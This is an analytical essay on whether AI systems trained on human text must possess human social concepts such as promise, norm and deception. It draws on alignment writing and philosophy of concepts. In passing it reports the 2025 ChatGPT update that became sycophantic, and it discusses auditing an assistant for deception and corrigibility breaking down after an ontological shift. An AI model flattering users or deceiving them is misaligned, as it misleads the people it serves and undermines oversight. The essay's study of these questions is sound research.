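# Can an AI trained in the human world lack the concepts of human social life?

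## The claim, its opposite and the terms

AI alignment research tries to make AI systems do what their developers and users intend. Researchers in the field disagree about which concepts an advanced system would think in. People deal with one another using a fairly small set of concepts, which this report calls the core social concepts: agent, belief, intention, promise, norm, permission, blame, consent, deception and role. The claim is that an AI trained on human material and acting among people cannot coherently lack these concepts. The opposite claim is that such a system could think without them and still be very capable.

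The best-known statement of the opposite claim comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). His *AGI Ruin* (2022) lists 43 reasons to expect advanced AI to end in catastrophe. Number 33, known as "Lethality 33", is that "the AI doesn't have thoughts built up from the same concepts you use". His example was GPT-3, a language model from 2020. He thought it very likely that nothing inside it would translate well into human thinking, even for someone who could interpret the numbers inside it. Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, replied in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022) that this was wildly overconfident, and that AI systems might plausibly learn much of how to think by predicting humans. *The Persona Selection Model* (2026), by Marks, Lindsey and Olah of Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, goes further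 and says that human concepts "appear to be the native language in which AI assistants operate". The three researchers were describing their experience of the systems, and they say they are unsure how much of an assistant's behaviour their account covers.

A system's ontology is the set of kinds of thing it represents the world as containing. *Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?*, an essay on the University of Chicago's existential-risk site, points out that an agent can have more than one. A physicist, for example, uses an ontology of electrons and fields at work and one that includes neighbours and debts at home. An alien concept is a concept in a system's ontology that has no short and reliable translation into human concepts. The essay's point affects how to interpret Lethality 33, because a system could have many alien concepts and also an ordinary concept of a promise. Even if a promise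 were not among its basic concepts, the system might build the concept from others, as English speakers say "the day after tomorrow" where Germans have a single word.

*My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky* (John Wentworth, 2024) gives a simplified version of Yudkowsky's view, in which human concepts have no faithful translation into the AI's internal language, perhaps because the translation would be too long to fit in the system. If Yudkowsky is right, Wentworth would actually expect a translation to exist but to be long, so that developers would need very high precision to instil it. "Lacking" a concept can therefore mean anything from having no way to represent a promise to having only a clumsy one. Yudkowsky's reply to Wentworth was milder than his 2022 text. He would not be surprised to find distinct thoughts about electrons in an AI, and he expects the largest differences in concepts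 whose boundaries depend on the thinker's own internals, such as "easy to understand".

### What "trained in the human world" covers

A modern language model develops its concepts in training; nobody writes them in by hand. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey by more than a hundred independent experts, deep learning works by adjusting the strengths of connections between layers of simple processing units when the model makes mistakes. The features the model uses are whatever results from this adjustment. So if a model has a concept of a promise, some stage of its training made that concept useful. The stages differ a good deal in how much of human life they contain.

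In pre-training, the first stage, the developer trains the model to predict how documents continue, using an enormous collection of books, news articles, code and forum conversations. Marks and colleagues gave a version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 that had only been pre-trained the beginning of a story about Linda, who wants a former colleague, David, to recommend her for a job. In the finished text, David, who secretly wants the same job, writes her a lukewarm reference. They argue that generating this text requires modelling what Linda and David believe, intend and want. Much of the dispute is over whether they are justified in saying "requires".

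Pre-training gives the system a very broad record of people promising, excusing, accusing and forgiving, but nobody in that record is talking to the model or holding it to anything. Yudkowsky adds, in item 32 of his list, that words only trace the thoughts behind them and that no dataset can contain the rest of human thinking. But Christiano thinks AI systems could plausibly learn a great deal about thinking from language, even if language is a very shallow shadow of thought, because prediction gives such quick feedback.

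Human judgements enter after pre-training. OpenAI said in 2025 that it updates ChatGPT by taking a pre-trained model, fine-tuning it on ideal responses written by humans or by existing models, and then applying reinforcement learning (training that strengthens whatever earns a high score) with reward signals from several sources. At this stage the system receives approval and disapproval of its own output, which pre-training never supplies. But the approval arrives as a number, without the reasons, and this can leave out a lot. In April 2025, for example, OpenAI released an update that made ChatGPT overly obsequious. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that OpenAI blamed overtraining on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down reactions. Those reactions showed whether people were pleased, but carried much less information about whether the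 answer was honest.

Reinforcement learning on tasks is the least human part of the training process. *Won't LLMs be like the humans in the data they're trained on?*, from the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, notes that developers now also train models on accuracy at computer-generated mathematics problems. These problems expose the system to right and wrong answers but to nothing about people. Marks and colleagues expect that a massive increase in this later training would leave models less like their pre-trained originals. They can imagine it eroding the human-like character of assistants, for instance if developers trained them on industrial sensor readings or had them run hundreds of factories directly. Developers substantially scaled up post-training (everything after pre-training) during 2025, but Marks and colleagues' impression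 is that their account did not become a worse guide.

Last, people use the trained system. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that almost a billion people use general-purpose AI, and describes AI agents, systems that act in the world with limited human oversight, as increasingly capable but still prone to basic errors. In a statement quoted in Constellation Research's *OpenAI delivers postmortem on GPT-4o's sycophancy*, OpenAI said that people had started to ask ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which it had not seen as much a year before. Deployment exposes a system to requests from particular people who have their own purposes and will be annoyed if it gets them wrong. The effect on what models learn is mostly indirect. It occurs when developers turn users' reactions into a training signal, or when text about today's assistants ends up in the pre-training data for later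 ones.

### Saturday's dinner

Suppose an assistant has access to its user's messages and calendar. The user's sister has invited him to dinner on Saturday and he has accepted. He writes to the assistant: "Get me out of Saturday's dinner without hurting my sister."

Several actions would fit his words but appall him. The assistant could tell the other guests that the dinner is off. It could send nothing, because a message might hurt her, and leave her with an empty chair. To see what is wrong with these actions and find a better one, the assistant seems to need all of the core social concepts.

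| Concept | Where the task calls for it |
|---|---|
| Agent | The user, his sister and the other guests each have purposes of their own |
| Belief | The sister expects him, and will draw conclusions from a late excuse |
| Intention | He wants to be absent; he does not want the dinner to fail |
| Promise | His acceptance committed him, and she can release him from it |
| Norm | A host can expect some notice and some sort of apology |
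| Permission | The assistant may or may not write in his name, or pass on his real reason |
| Blame | She may hold him responsible, or his assistant, or his employer |
| Consent | He has to agree to the message that goes out, and she to any other date |
| Deception | An invented illness would give her a false belief on purpose |
| Role | A brother, a guest and an assistant owe her different things |

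The example shows only that the assistant seems to need these concepts. A system trained on enough messages of this kind, and the replies to them, might write a graceful one without having a concept of a promise. Whether the system has the concept is the question of possession. It is easy to confuse this with two other questions. The question of match is whether the system's concept agrees with the user's. The assistant may have a concept of hurting someone that covers only visible distress, so that a lie the sister never discovers counts as harmless, and the user may disagree. The question of guidance is whether the system acts on the concept. An assistant could understand that an invented illness is a deception and send the message anyway.

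Yudkowsky and Soares's supplement illustrates the difference between having human concepts and being like humans. It compares a language model to an actress who learns to predict every drunk in a bar without getting drunk herself. The comparison is a good reason to doubt that predicting people makes a system like them. But the actress plainly has the concept of drunkenness, so the comparison gives no reason to doubt that the model has it too.

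### Three readings of "cannot coherently lack"

The phrase "cannot coherently lack" hides claims of very different strength.

A concept-lacking duplicate is an imagined system that handles the dinner, and the rest of human social life, as well as a competent person but has no social concepts. On the logical reading, this description contradicts itself, as that of a bachelor with a wife does. Anyone who defends this reading needs an account of what it is to have a concept, and the account must imply that any system with these abilities has social concepts. The duplicate is comparable to a philosophical zombie, an imagined being physically identical to a person but without conscious experience. Measurements of actual models cannot settle whether the logical reading is correct. A single consistent description of a duplicate would refute it, even if no one could ever build one.

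That argument does not involve training. A model could go through every stage described above and still be socially incompetent, in which case the logical reading would not apply to it. To reach a conclusion about AI trained in the human world, a defender of the logical reading also has to show that the training produces social competence, which is an empirical question.

On the resource reading, the lack is possible, but only for a mind with unlimited computing power. Such a mind could work out the sister's reply from the motions of the particles in her body, without classifying anything as a promise or an excuse. Real systems have limited memory and computing power, so the argument has to compare how much of each the task takes with the concept and without it. It is easy to show that the particle-by-particle method is hopeless, but this is far from enough to defend the resource reading.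 The defender also has to rule out an unfamiliar vocabulary, neither physics nor ours, that might do the job equally well with little memory and computation.

On the training reading, a system without the concepts is possible and perhaps even practical to build, but training of the present kind is unlikely to produce one. The evidence for this concerns what training tends to find. Marks and colleagues argue, for example, that deep learning probably has an inductive bias (a tendency to find some solutions rather than others that fit the training equally well) towards reusing what pre-training has already built, including its models of people. Claims of this kind can be true to different degrees, and may hold for some training methods but not others. Wentworth puts the probability that Yudkowsky is basically right about alien ontologies at about 10 to 20 per cent. A probability like that is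 a sensible way to express a forecast about the systems people will build, but would be a strange way to report that a system without the concepts is a contradiction.

If the logical reading is true, no training can yield a socially competent system without the concepts. The training reading does not imply the logical one. Even if a hundred models all turned out to have a concept of a promise, a duplicate that lacked the concept would be as conceivable as before. The word "coherently" points to the logical reading, but most practical decisions about AI need only the training reading, because they concern systems that will exist rather than ones that are possible only in principle.

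### Why alignment depends on the answer

People use human concepts to tell AI systems what to do, as in the dinner request. If the system has no concepts that faithfully match "promise" and "hurt", the user has not conveyed what he wanted, even if the system is willing to comply. The natural abstraction hypothesis is that many different learners in the same world converge on roughly the same high-level concepts. Wentworth argues that if this hypothesis fails badly, AI systems cannot reliably follow instructions, and an AI that cares about keeping humans around will care about its own conception of "humans", which may not include us. In that case, he finds a 99 per cent probability of doom entirely reasonable. If the hypothesis broadly holds, he thinks technical solutions could still work. His argument assumes superhuman systems that pursue goals with great force. An imperfect match between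 concepts would matter much less in an assistant that only drafts messages.

Safety properties also depend on human social concepts. Corrigibility, a system's readiness to let people correct it or shut it down, is defined in terms of people and what counts as their correcting something. *Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?* distinguishes learning that a particular thing exists, such as a dog called Fido, from an ontological shift, in which an agent comes to believe or disbelieve in a whole class of things. Developers might specify corrigibility successfully, but the agent might later stop believing that human beings exist. The author does not know how serious this problem will be in practice. In *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*, the philosopher Carlsmith argues that a world transformed by AI will probably differ from ours in many ways, and that people will have to extend their concepts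 and practices to it and will probably want AI to help. An AI that lacked the concept of consent, for example, could hardly help people extend it.

Interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model, also relies on shared concepts. An auditor who wants to know whether an assistant is deceiving its user would naturally look for an internal state that also appears when the model processes stories about human liars. Marks and colleagues expect this to work because they think a deceiving assistant will draw on the representation of deception that the model formed in pre-training. If the assistant's internal states resembled no human concept of deception, the auditor would have no examples to start from. Marks and colleagues also point out that the present evidence could mislead, because representations carried over from pre-training may be easier to interpret than those that arise later.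 If so, researchers are finding human-like representations because those are the ones they can interpret with today's tools.

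## What it is to have a concept of a promise or a norm

An auditor looking for a concept of deception inside a model needs some idea of what would count as finding one. Philosophers have given at least four accounts of what it is to have a concept. The choice between them seldom matters for people, because a person who meets one account's criteria nearly always meets the others'. A child who can pick out promises can usually also say what follows from one, accepts correction about how to use the word, and lives among people who hold her to her promises. A language model might meet some of these criteria without the others, so the choice of account matters much more for models.

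### Sorting, inferring, deferring and taking part

The simplest account is that having a concept means sorting cases correctly. A person has the concept of a promise if she counts "You can rely on me for Saturday" as a promise and "I'll probably come" as something weaker, and can do the same with remarks she has never heard before. This makes it easy to test whether someone has the concept, but a system can sort fairly well by a cue that has little to do with promising. An email filter that looks for the words "I promise" would wrongly count "I promise you he's lying", which is an assurance about a fact, and would miss "See you on Saturday" when it is meant as a promise. Harder cases like these would show that the filter lacks the concept, but some philosophers think that even a system that sorted every case correctly could lack it.

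For Wilfrid Sellars and Robert Brandom, who developed Sellars's ideas, having a concept means being able to draw the right inferences with it. Brandom gives the example of a parrot that squawks "That's red" whenever it sees something red. The parrot may report red things as reliably as a person, but it does not conclude that the thing is coloured, or that it is not green. Having the concept of a promise likewise means being able to draw many inferences. If the user has promised his sister to come on Saturday, he owes it to her to come, and preferring to stay at home is no excuse. She can complain if he stays away. If she releases him from the promise, he no longer owes it. If he promised only because someone threatened him, he probably never owed it.

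Brandom describes using a concept as taking part in a practice of giving and asking for reasons, in which speakers are answerable for what they say. If drawing the right inferences about promises is enough to have the concept, there is a strong case that a good language model has it. The case is weaker if the speaker must also be answerable for those inferences, since people who are angry about a chatbot's broken assurance tend to complain to the company that runs it.

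Both accounts require a good deal of the individual thinker. Tyler Burge argued in *Individualism and the Mental* (1979) that people regularly think with concepts they only partly understand. His example is a patient who believes that his arthritis has spread to his thigh. Arthritis affects only the joints, and the patient gives up the belief when his doctor tells him so. Burge holds that the patient had the concept of arthritis all along, because he was relying on a word whose meaning his community keeps fixed. Someone who falsely believes that only written promises bind could likewise have the concept of a promise.

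Language models learn from the usage of a whole community, so this account seems to make it easy for them to have concepts. But the patient defers to his doctor, and presumably would not defer to a stranger. An assistant that gives way to any user who objects is not deferring in Burge's sense, because it doesn't distinguish people who are correcting its use of a word from people who are merely displeased.

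Ludwig Wittgenstein set the most demanding conditions for having a concept, though he would not have called his view a theory. In *Philosophical Investigations* (1953) he imagines a pupil who has learned to continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8. After 1000 the pupil writes 1004, 1008, 1012, and insists that he is going on in the same way. No finite set of examples rules out his interpretation, and a formula does not help, because he could apply that in his own way too. On a common reading of Wittgenstein, 1002 is correct because people share a practice of teaching, correcting and continuing such series. They can share it because they have similar reactions, needs and activities, a background he called a form of life. To have the concept of a promise would then be to take part in a life where people rely on one another's word when they make plans, feel let down when it is broken, and make amends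 when they break it. A language model is trained on text about such a life but has taken part in very little of it.

Whether the concept-lacking duplicate, which is socially competent but has no social concepts, is a contradiction depends on which account of having a concept we choose. If having a concept consists in sorting and inferring, the duplicate is a contradiction, because social competence requires both. If having a concept also requires a form of life, a duplicate could do everything a competent person does and still lack the concept because it has the wrong history or surroundings.

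### An observer at a red light

Three terms make it possible to describe what a system can do without first choosing between these accounts.

To track a social fact is to represent it well enough to predict what people will do because of it. A restaurant's booking software may have learned that diners who confirm by telephone turn up more often than those who don't. To that extent it tracks promising, but it cannot determine whether a diner who confirmed and then missed the booking because their child fell ill has wronged the restaurant.

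Mastery of a concept is the ability to apply it to new cases, draw the inferences it licenses, and explain and correct its use. This combines the requirements of the sorting and inferential accounts, but a follower of Wittgenstein can say that a system might have mastery and still lack the concept.

Being committed to a norm means being guided by it in one's own conduct, which takes more than knowing that it guides others. A confidence trickster has mastery of promising, since he makes his living by knowing what his victims will think he owes them, but he has no commitment to keeping promises. Commitment can also come before full mastery, as when a small child feels bound by a promise but could not explain when promises lapse.

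In *Law as the Union of Primary and Secondary Rules*, a chapter of *The Concept of Law* (1961), the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart described a man who tracks a rule very well but has no mastery of it. Hart was arguing against the theory that "you have an obligation" means "you will probably suffer if you don't comply". He drew on Wittgenstein and the Oxford philosopher J. L. Austin, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Law and Language*.

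Hart describes an observer who has watched a traffic signal on a busy street for some time and says only that when the light turns red, the traffic will probably stop. He treats the light as a sign that traffic will stop, as clouds are a sign of rain, while the drivers treat it as a signal to stop, and so as a reason to stop. Hart grants that the observer can also learn which deviations bring reproof or punishment, and might use this knowledge to live among the group without getting into trouble. But as long as he keeps to this point of view, he cannot describe their life in terms of rules at all.

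He must lack something more than acceptance of the rule, because an anthropologist could report that the drivers accept a rule about red lights without accepting it herself, and she plainly has the concept. Shapiro, in *What Is the Internal Point of View?* (2006), points out that Hart himself takes the anthropologist's position when he writes as a theorist. Shapiro also separates both kinds of observer from the "bad man" described by the American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes, a man who lives under the law and cares about it only to avoid sanctions. The positions compare as follows.

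| Person | What the red light is to them | Tracking | Mastery | Commitment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hart's observer | A sign that cars will probably stop | Yes | No | No |
| Anthropologist | Something the drivers treat as a reason to stop | Yes | Yes | No |
| "Bad man" | A warning that driving on may cost him a fine | Yes | Possibly | No |
| Ordinary driver | A reason to stop, and to criticise those who don't | Usually | Usually | Yes |

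The observer therefore lacks the idea that something can be a reason for the drivers, and that someone who ignores it has made a mistake even if nothing happens to him. The observer considers only the risk of something unpleasant, while competent people also consider obligation. Hart gives two cases that show the difference. A man who has bribed the police may have no chance of being caught for failing to report for military service, yet he still has an obligation to report. A man threatened by a gunman can expect harm if he refuses to hand over his money, but he has no obligation to hand it over.

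Hart's observer might not stay so limited if he listened as well as watched, because many of the reactions he has to predict are sentences. To predict what a pedestrian will shout at a driver who ran the light, and which excuses she will accept, he has to expect that "I was taking my wife to hospital" will usually work and that "I was late for golf" will not. A language model in pre-training is like an observer who cannot see the street but has a vast record of what people say about it. In that record people say that the man who bribed the police still had his obligation, and a model that confuses having an obligation with risking punishment will predict such remarks badly. Training on text therefore creates pressure against the confusion Hart described, though this does not prove that the model has the concept of an obligation.

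The ordinary driver, unlike the anthropologist, has what Hart called the internal point of view. Shapiro interprets this as a practical attitude. Someone who accepts a rule intends to conform to it, criticises people who do not, using words such as "ought" and "wrong", and does not object when others criticise them too. This attitude requires no particular feeling. Hart allows that people may accept rules out of long-term self-interest, from habit, or because they want to do as others do, and on Shapiro's reading a judge could accept the law simply to collect a salary. Commitment in this sense does not require a conscience, which makes it easier to ask whether a machine has it.

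Adopting a rule as a standard still requires more than conforming to it. Lecture notes from Pomona College describe a driver who stops at a stop sign to avoid being caught before he can blow up a bomb. He may stop at every sign on the way, but he would drive on if he knew that nobody was looking. The salaried judge is different because she has adopted the rule as a standard for her own and others' conduct, whatever led her to adopt it. The boundary between the two cases is not very sharp. Kaplan (2022), in *The Internal Point of View*, says that philosophers have written a great deal about this attitude but still lack an adequate account of it, and sets out to supply one.

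### Money, marriage and promises

Hart's observer can describe the cars correctly without mentioning the drivers' attitudes. Nobody can describe money or marriage correctly that way, because people's attitudes are part of what makes the facts about them true. The philosopher John Searle based his theory of society on this difference. He distinguished brute facts, such as the height of a mountain, which hold whatever anyone thinks about them, from institutional facts, which hold only because people collectively treat them as holding. According to an essay on Searle's theory in The New York Review of Books, galaxies can exist without any minds that apply the concept of a galaxy, but money cannot exist without people who apply the concept of money. Money is still not a matter of private opinion. *To know for a fact* (Times Higher Education, 1995) points out that the paper in your pocket really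 is cash, though no physical property makes it so.

Searle explains in *Human Social Reality and Language* that a twenty-euro note can pay for lunch only because people accept it as having a certain status, whereas a knife cuts because of its physical structure. The general form for assigning such a status is "X counts as Y in context C", and the Y in one case can be the X in the next. Certain noises count as an English sentence, uttering certain sentences counts as making a promise, some promises count as entering a contract, and some contracts count as getting married. At each step people acquire rights and duties, which give them reasons to act that do not depend on what they want.

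Searle later had to loosen the formula, because in some cases there is no X. Most of the money in a bank has no physical existence beyond the records of it on computer disks. A corporation is neither its buildings nor its staff. People can also create a status without an established rule, as when a group of friends makes Sally the boss by putting off decisions until she arrives.

The cases without an X strengthen the argument. Notes, coins and database entries have nothing physical in common that other paper, metal and data lack. They all count as money because of how people treat them, so any system that classifies new cases of money correctly must respond to how people treat things. The system need not share people's attitudes or use our word, and it might draw the category's boundaries somewhat differently. But it could not represent money as money without representing some attitudes.

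Searle also holds that language is the fundamental institution. He thinks a tribe could have a language without money or government, but not money or government without a language. Tieffenbach finds it far from obvious that the thoughts behind institutional facts need words. For marriage to exist, people might need only to have the concept of it and together apply it to certain couples.

The disagreement matters for a system that learns from text. Text can only describe a coconut, but it can contain an actual promise. When someone promises in a letter to repay a loan, he makes the promise by writing and sending the letter. If Searle is right, people create much of social reality through language, which is what language models learn from. If social reality depends mostly on unspoken acceptance, the written record will have gaps wherever people saw no need to say anything.

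### Could one concept be missing alone?

Searle says that no institutional fact exists on its own, and the concepts of such facts seem to be similarly connected. To have the concept of a promise, someone needs at least the concepts of intending, owing and releasing. Someone who did not understand intention could not distinguish a sincere promise from one the speaker never meant to keep, and someone who did not understand owing would take a promise to be only a prediction of what the speaker will do.

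Hart shows why release matters by imagining a society that has only primary rules, which require or forbid actions. In the extreme case, nobody can release anyone else from a duty, because that takes a second kind of rule, one that gives people the power to change duties. Hart adds that promising itself depends on an elementary rule of this second kind, since a promise creates a new duty. An assistant that had a concept of only the first kind of rule might accept that guests have a duty to attend the dinner, but it could not understand how the user took on that duty by saying yes, or what it would mean for him to ask his sister to release him.

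Removing only the concept of a promise would do much less damage. A system that understood intending, owing and releasing could still work out, in more steps, that people have a way of putting themselves under a duty that the other person can cancel. A system could also understand norms of etiquette but not obligations. Hart observes that people say "you ought to take your hat off" without supposing that anyone has an obligation to do so. A system that understood only etiquette would not understand the serious social pressure behind obligations or the familiar conflict between what someone owes and what he would like to do.

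Philosophers disagree about whether these connections between concepts are necessary. Sellars thought that a thinker can have one concept only by having many. Atomists, who follow Jerry Fodor, think that a creature could in principle have any concept without the others. In *Going Whole Hog* (2025), a defence of the view that ChatGPT has a mind, Cappelen and Dever point out that even a radical atomist can regard such cases as anomalies that we are unlikely ever to meet. So an auditor who found that a model understood owing and releasing would have good reason to expect that it understood promising, whether or not the connection is necessary.

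### Words without meanings

Many people think all this gives language models too much credit, because the models use words without grasping their meanings. Cappelen and Dever quote the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who calls the models "little more than autocomplete on steroids", and the writer Cal Newport, who says that ChatGPT imitates and does not create.

Emily Bender and Alexander Koller stated the objection more carefully in *Climbing towards NLU* (2020). They imagine an octopus that taps the undersea cable between two people stranded on separate islands and learns to imitate their messages from statistical patterns alone. One day one of them writes that a bear is chasing her and asks how to defend herself with some sticks. The octopus has never encountered a bear or a stick and cannot help. Bender and Koller think of meaning as a relation between language and what speakers intend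 to communicate, which lies outside language, and argue that no system can learn this relation from the form of language alone. Current models can easily suggest what to do with the sticks, so the story was wrong as a prediction of what they would be unable to do, but the claim about meaning does not depend on that prediction.

Ward (2025), in *Towards a Theory of AI Personhood*, describes two further grounds for doubt. One is the philosopher Paul Grice's theory that a speaker means something only if she intends her hearer to recognise that she intends to produce a response in him. On this theory, a system with no intentions would mean nothing by "I promise", however aptly it used the words. Whether this applies to language models depends on whether they have intentions. Ward notes that some philosophers would settle that by how a system is disposed to act, while others would look for internal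 representations. The other ground is the AI researcher Murray Shanahan's remark that humans learn language through embodied interaction in a shared world, while a language model is disembodied.

Cappelen and Dever reply that being a text predictor doesn't make a model just a text predictor, any more than being a basketball player makes Michael Jordan just a basketball player. A sceptic can add the premise that text prediction fully explains everything the model does. They answer that if "everything" includes understanding questions, the sceptic has conceded the point, and if it doesn't, the sceptic has assumed what was in dispute. This answer is incomplete, because an explanation can make a hypothesis unnecessary without assuming that it is false. Once you know how a thermostat's metal strip bends, you don't need to suppose that the thermostat believes the room is cold. But as they also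 say, nobody has yet explained a language model's conversation in that way.

Their positive argument has two premises. The first is the observation that ChatGPT understands questions and answers them. The second is that mental states come in networks. Anything that reliably answers questions on a topic knows things about it, and so has beliefs. Answering is also an action, and actions come with intentions and goals. They conclude that ChatGPT is a full linguistic and cognitive agent. Applied to the dinner, the argument would be that the assistant knows what "release" means because it gives a sensible answer about whether the sister can release her brother.

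The argument depends almost entirely on the observation, which Cappelen and Dever defend by saying that people detect minds correctly well over 99 per cent of the time and almost never mistake a refrigerator for a thinker. They think that stories like the octopus, or Searle's room in which a man answers in Chinese by following a rule book, show only that the evidence could mislead. If you see Jones standing over a corpse with a knife, the mere possibility that he is innocent should not make you less confident that he is guilty. A sceptic has to name a feature that minds need and show that models lack it.

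But people built up this record among other people, animals and household objects, which no one had trained to produce human-sounding text. If you learned that someone had spent months making Jones look guilty, the knife would be weaker evidence against him. Training on human text is a specific reason for caution of the kind that Cappelen and Dever ask for. It isn't decisive, because a system might learn to sound like someone who understands promises by coming to understand them. So I think the observation is decent evidence of mastery when the questions are new and difficult, but poor evidence when the model could have copied the answers.

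The two sides also assume different accounts of what it is to have a concept. Bender and Koller need something like the sorting account, plus a requirement that the thinker sort actual things and purposes, not just descriptions of them. This requirement is harder to meet for "coconut" than for "promise", since many promises consist of words. Shanahan's remark relies on something close to Wittgenstein's form of life. The remarks by Marcus and Newport are about how the system works, and imply nothing about its concepts without a further premise about what having a concept requires. Cappelen and Dever officially adopt no account. They deny being functionalists, who hold that mental states consist in what they do, and they treat behaviour only as evidence. But the behaviour they cite is competent answering, arguing and taking correction, which will mostly persuade readers who already think that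 having a concept shows in the inferences a thinker draws.

Someone who agrees with Wittgenstein could grant that ChatGPT answers every question about promises correctly and still deny that it has the concept of a promise, because it has never relied on a promise or had anyone rely on one it made. This denial would make little difference to the user who wants to get out of dinner. He needs an assistant with the mastery to understand what he owes his sister and enough commitment to honesty not to invent an illness.

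## Predicting people with and without a concept of agency

A system that gives good answers about promises may have come to understand them in training, or it may only sound as if it had. The main argument that training produces real understanding starts from what training rewards. It has four premises:

1. Training rewards a system for predicting what people say and do.
2. What people say and do depends on their beliefs, aims and norms.
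3. A learner with limited data and computing power predicts people best by representing their beliefs, aims and norms.
4. Training finds the methods that predict best, or something close to them.

The conclusion is that a trained system will represent people's beliefs, aims and norms. Without the premise about what training finds, which is easy to overlook, the argument would show only how a good predictor ought to work. The argument does not apply to a mind with unlimited resources, so it can support the resource and training readings of the claim but not the logical one.

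### Predicting text and predicting people

Pre-training rewards a model for predicting text. This often means predicting people, since a letter continues with whatever its writer says next. But the training score averages over every word, and grammar and topic are enough to predict most of them. If the user cancels Saturday's dinner, his sister might begin her reply with "No problem" or "But you promised", depending on what he told her earlier. That difference may affect only a few words in a reply of a hundred. Early in training, a model improves its score much more by learning to spell. It starts to gain from learning about promises once the easier improvements have run out, and a small or briefly trained model may never reach that point.

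The premise is only partly true of the later stages of training. Training on human ratings rewards a system for predicting what people will approve of, but training on computer-generated mathematics problems does not.

The premise that conduct depends on beliefs, aims and norms sounds like common sense. In *True Believers*, Dennett (1981) turned it into an explicit method, the intentional strategy. You treat a person as a rational agent and work out what she ought to believe, given what she has had the chance to learn. Then you work out what she ought to want, and predict that she will act to get it in light of her beliefs. Dennett contrasts this with predicting from the laws of physics and from a thing's design, as when you expect an alarm clock to ring at the time it is set for without knowing what is inside it.

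To show how powerful the strategy is, Dennett imagines the US secretary of state announcing that he is a paid agent of the KGB. Anyone could predict dozens of consequences of this unprecedented event. The president will confer with the cabinet and suspend the secretary during the investigations, reporters will write about it, editorials will comment on the reports, and readers will write letters about the editorials. Dennett thinks no practical extension of physics or biology could predict any of this. Many of these predictions also rely on roles and norms, since it is the president's job to suspend the secretary and the newspapers' job to comment.

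The intentional strategy is less good at predicting details. It cannot predict the exact words a politician will use in a speech, and in chess it usually narrows an opponent's many legal moves down to about half a dozen. Habit can also be a better guide. A commuter's past journeys probably predict which train she will take tomorrow better than any theory of her aims. Dennett says that the strategy works with people almost all the time, but that someone may one day find another way of predicting them. The strategy's success shows that beliefs, aims and norms are a good basis for prediction, but the argument holds only if they are the best basis for a learner with limited resources.

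### Ten behaviours after a loan

Representing a promise could save a learner resources. Suppose one person hands another £200, and an observer records ten yes-or-no facts, such as whether the money comes back on time, whether the recipient apologises for anything, whether the giver sends a reminder, and whether the giver complains to a friend. These facts have 2¹⁰, or 1,024, possible combinations. A learner that stores the probability of each combination needs 1,023 numbers, because the probabilities add up to one and the last can be calculated from the rest.

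Now suppose the learner uses one hidden variable, whether there was a promise to repay. It then needs 21 numbers. One is how often there is a promise, and the other 20 are the probabilities of each of the ten behaviours with and without a promise.

The learner can also use these 21 numbers to predict some behaviours from others. Suppose that half of all such payments come with a promise. Recipients who promised set themselves a reminder 80 per cent of the time, and other recipients 20 per cent. Givers who received a promise ask about the money 60 per cent of the time, and other givers 10 per cent. If the recipient sets a reminder and the giver asks about the money, the odds that there was a promise rise from even to 24 to 1, a probability of 96 per cent. If 70 per cent of recipients who promised apologise, and 10 per cent of the others, the expected chance of an apology rises from 40 per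 cent to about 68 per cent. The learner can make this prediction even if it has never seen this combination of behaviours.

A learner that stores every combination cannot do this. In records of 2,000 loans, each combination appears about twice on average, too rarely to tell the common ones from the rare ones. A learner that uses the hidden variable estimates each of its 21 numbers from hundreds of loans. A modern neural network could easily store 1,023 numbers, but the total doubles with every added behaviour. With thirty behaviours, a learner would need over a billion numbers to store every combination and 61 to use the hidden variable.

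The saving assumes that once you know whether there was a promise, knowing one behaviour doesn't help you predict another. This is false for real loans, because among people who promised, those who pay late will hear more complaints than those who pay on time. The learner can allow for this by letting the other nine behaviours depend on both the promise and whether the money came back on time. This takes 39 numbers, which is still a large saving.

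Once repayment has an effect of its own, a model can leave out the promise and make the other nine behaviours depend only on whether the money came back. This model needs just 19 numbers, the fewest so far, but it predicts badly because it predicts as many complaints about a birthday present that nobody returns as about an unpaid debt. A learner therefore has reason to represent promises because they add a lot of accuracy for very few extra numbers, not because they make the model smaller.

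| What the learner stores | Numbers needed | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Every combination of the ten behaviours | 1,023 | Too little data for each combination |
| A two-way hidden variable | 21 | Ignores the effect of late payment |
| A two-way hidden variable and the effect of late payment | 39 | Treats all promises alike |
| A three-way hidden variable | 32 | Ignores the effect of late payment |
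| Only whether the money came back | 19 | Confuses presents with debts |

The data don't label the hidden variable "a promise". The learner looks for the division of cases that makes the behaviours easiest to predict, and several divisions might do about equally well. For example, it might divide cases by whether the giver expects her money back. In most loans the borrower has promised to repay and the lender expects repayment, but a lender may have forgotten the loan, or died without telling her heirs about it. Some borrowers repay even then, and a learner that represents only the giver's expectations will not predict this. Varied data can therefore rule out many rivals to our concept, though, as with Wittgenstein's pupil, no finite set of examples rules out all of them.

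A learner might also do better with distinctions that people don't make. With a three-way division, it could separate solemn promises from casual ones, or find a grouping that has no name in English. *Dialectics for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that the pressure to predict more keeps making concepts split, merge and change their boundaries. If so, a system that predicts people better than we do might have drawn its boundaries in different places. The loan example gives us good reason to expect that a limited learner will represent something like a promise, but much less reason to expect that its version will match ours.

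### Would different learners find the same concepts?

The natural abstraction hypothesis is a reason to expect an AI's concepts to match people's. In AXRP's 2022 interview *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth*, Wentworth says that different learners converge on concepts that are mostly the ones people use, and that these concepts come mostly from information that remains relevant at a distance.

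Wentworth gives the example of a water bottle. To predict how it will affect things elsewhere in the room, you need about six numbers for its position and orientation, and perhaps a few more for the lid, but nothing about its individual molecules. He has proved a result about this, the telephone theorem, for worlds where things directly affect only their neighbours. In such a world, the only information that still matters far away is information passed on perfectly at every step, and noise destroys the rest. Promises seem to fit this fairly well. A month after a man borrows £200, the pitch of his voice when he asked for it no longer matters to anyone, but he and the lender may both still act on his promise to repay her by June.

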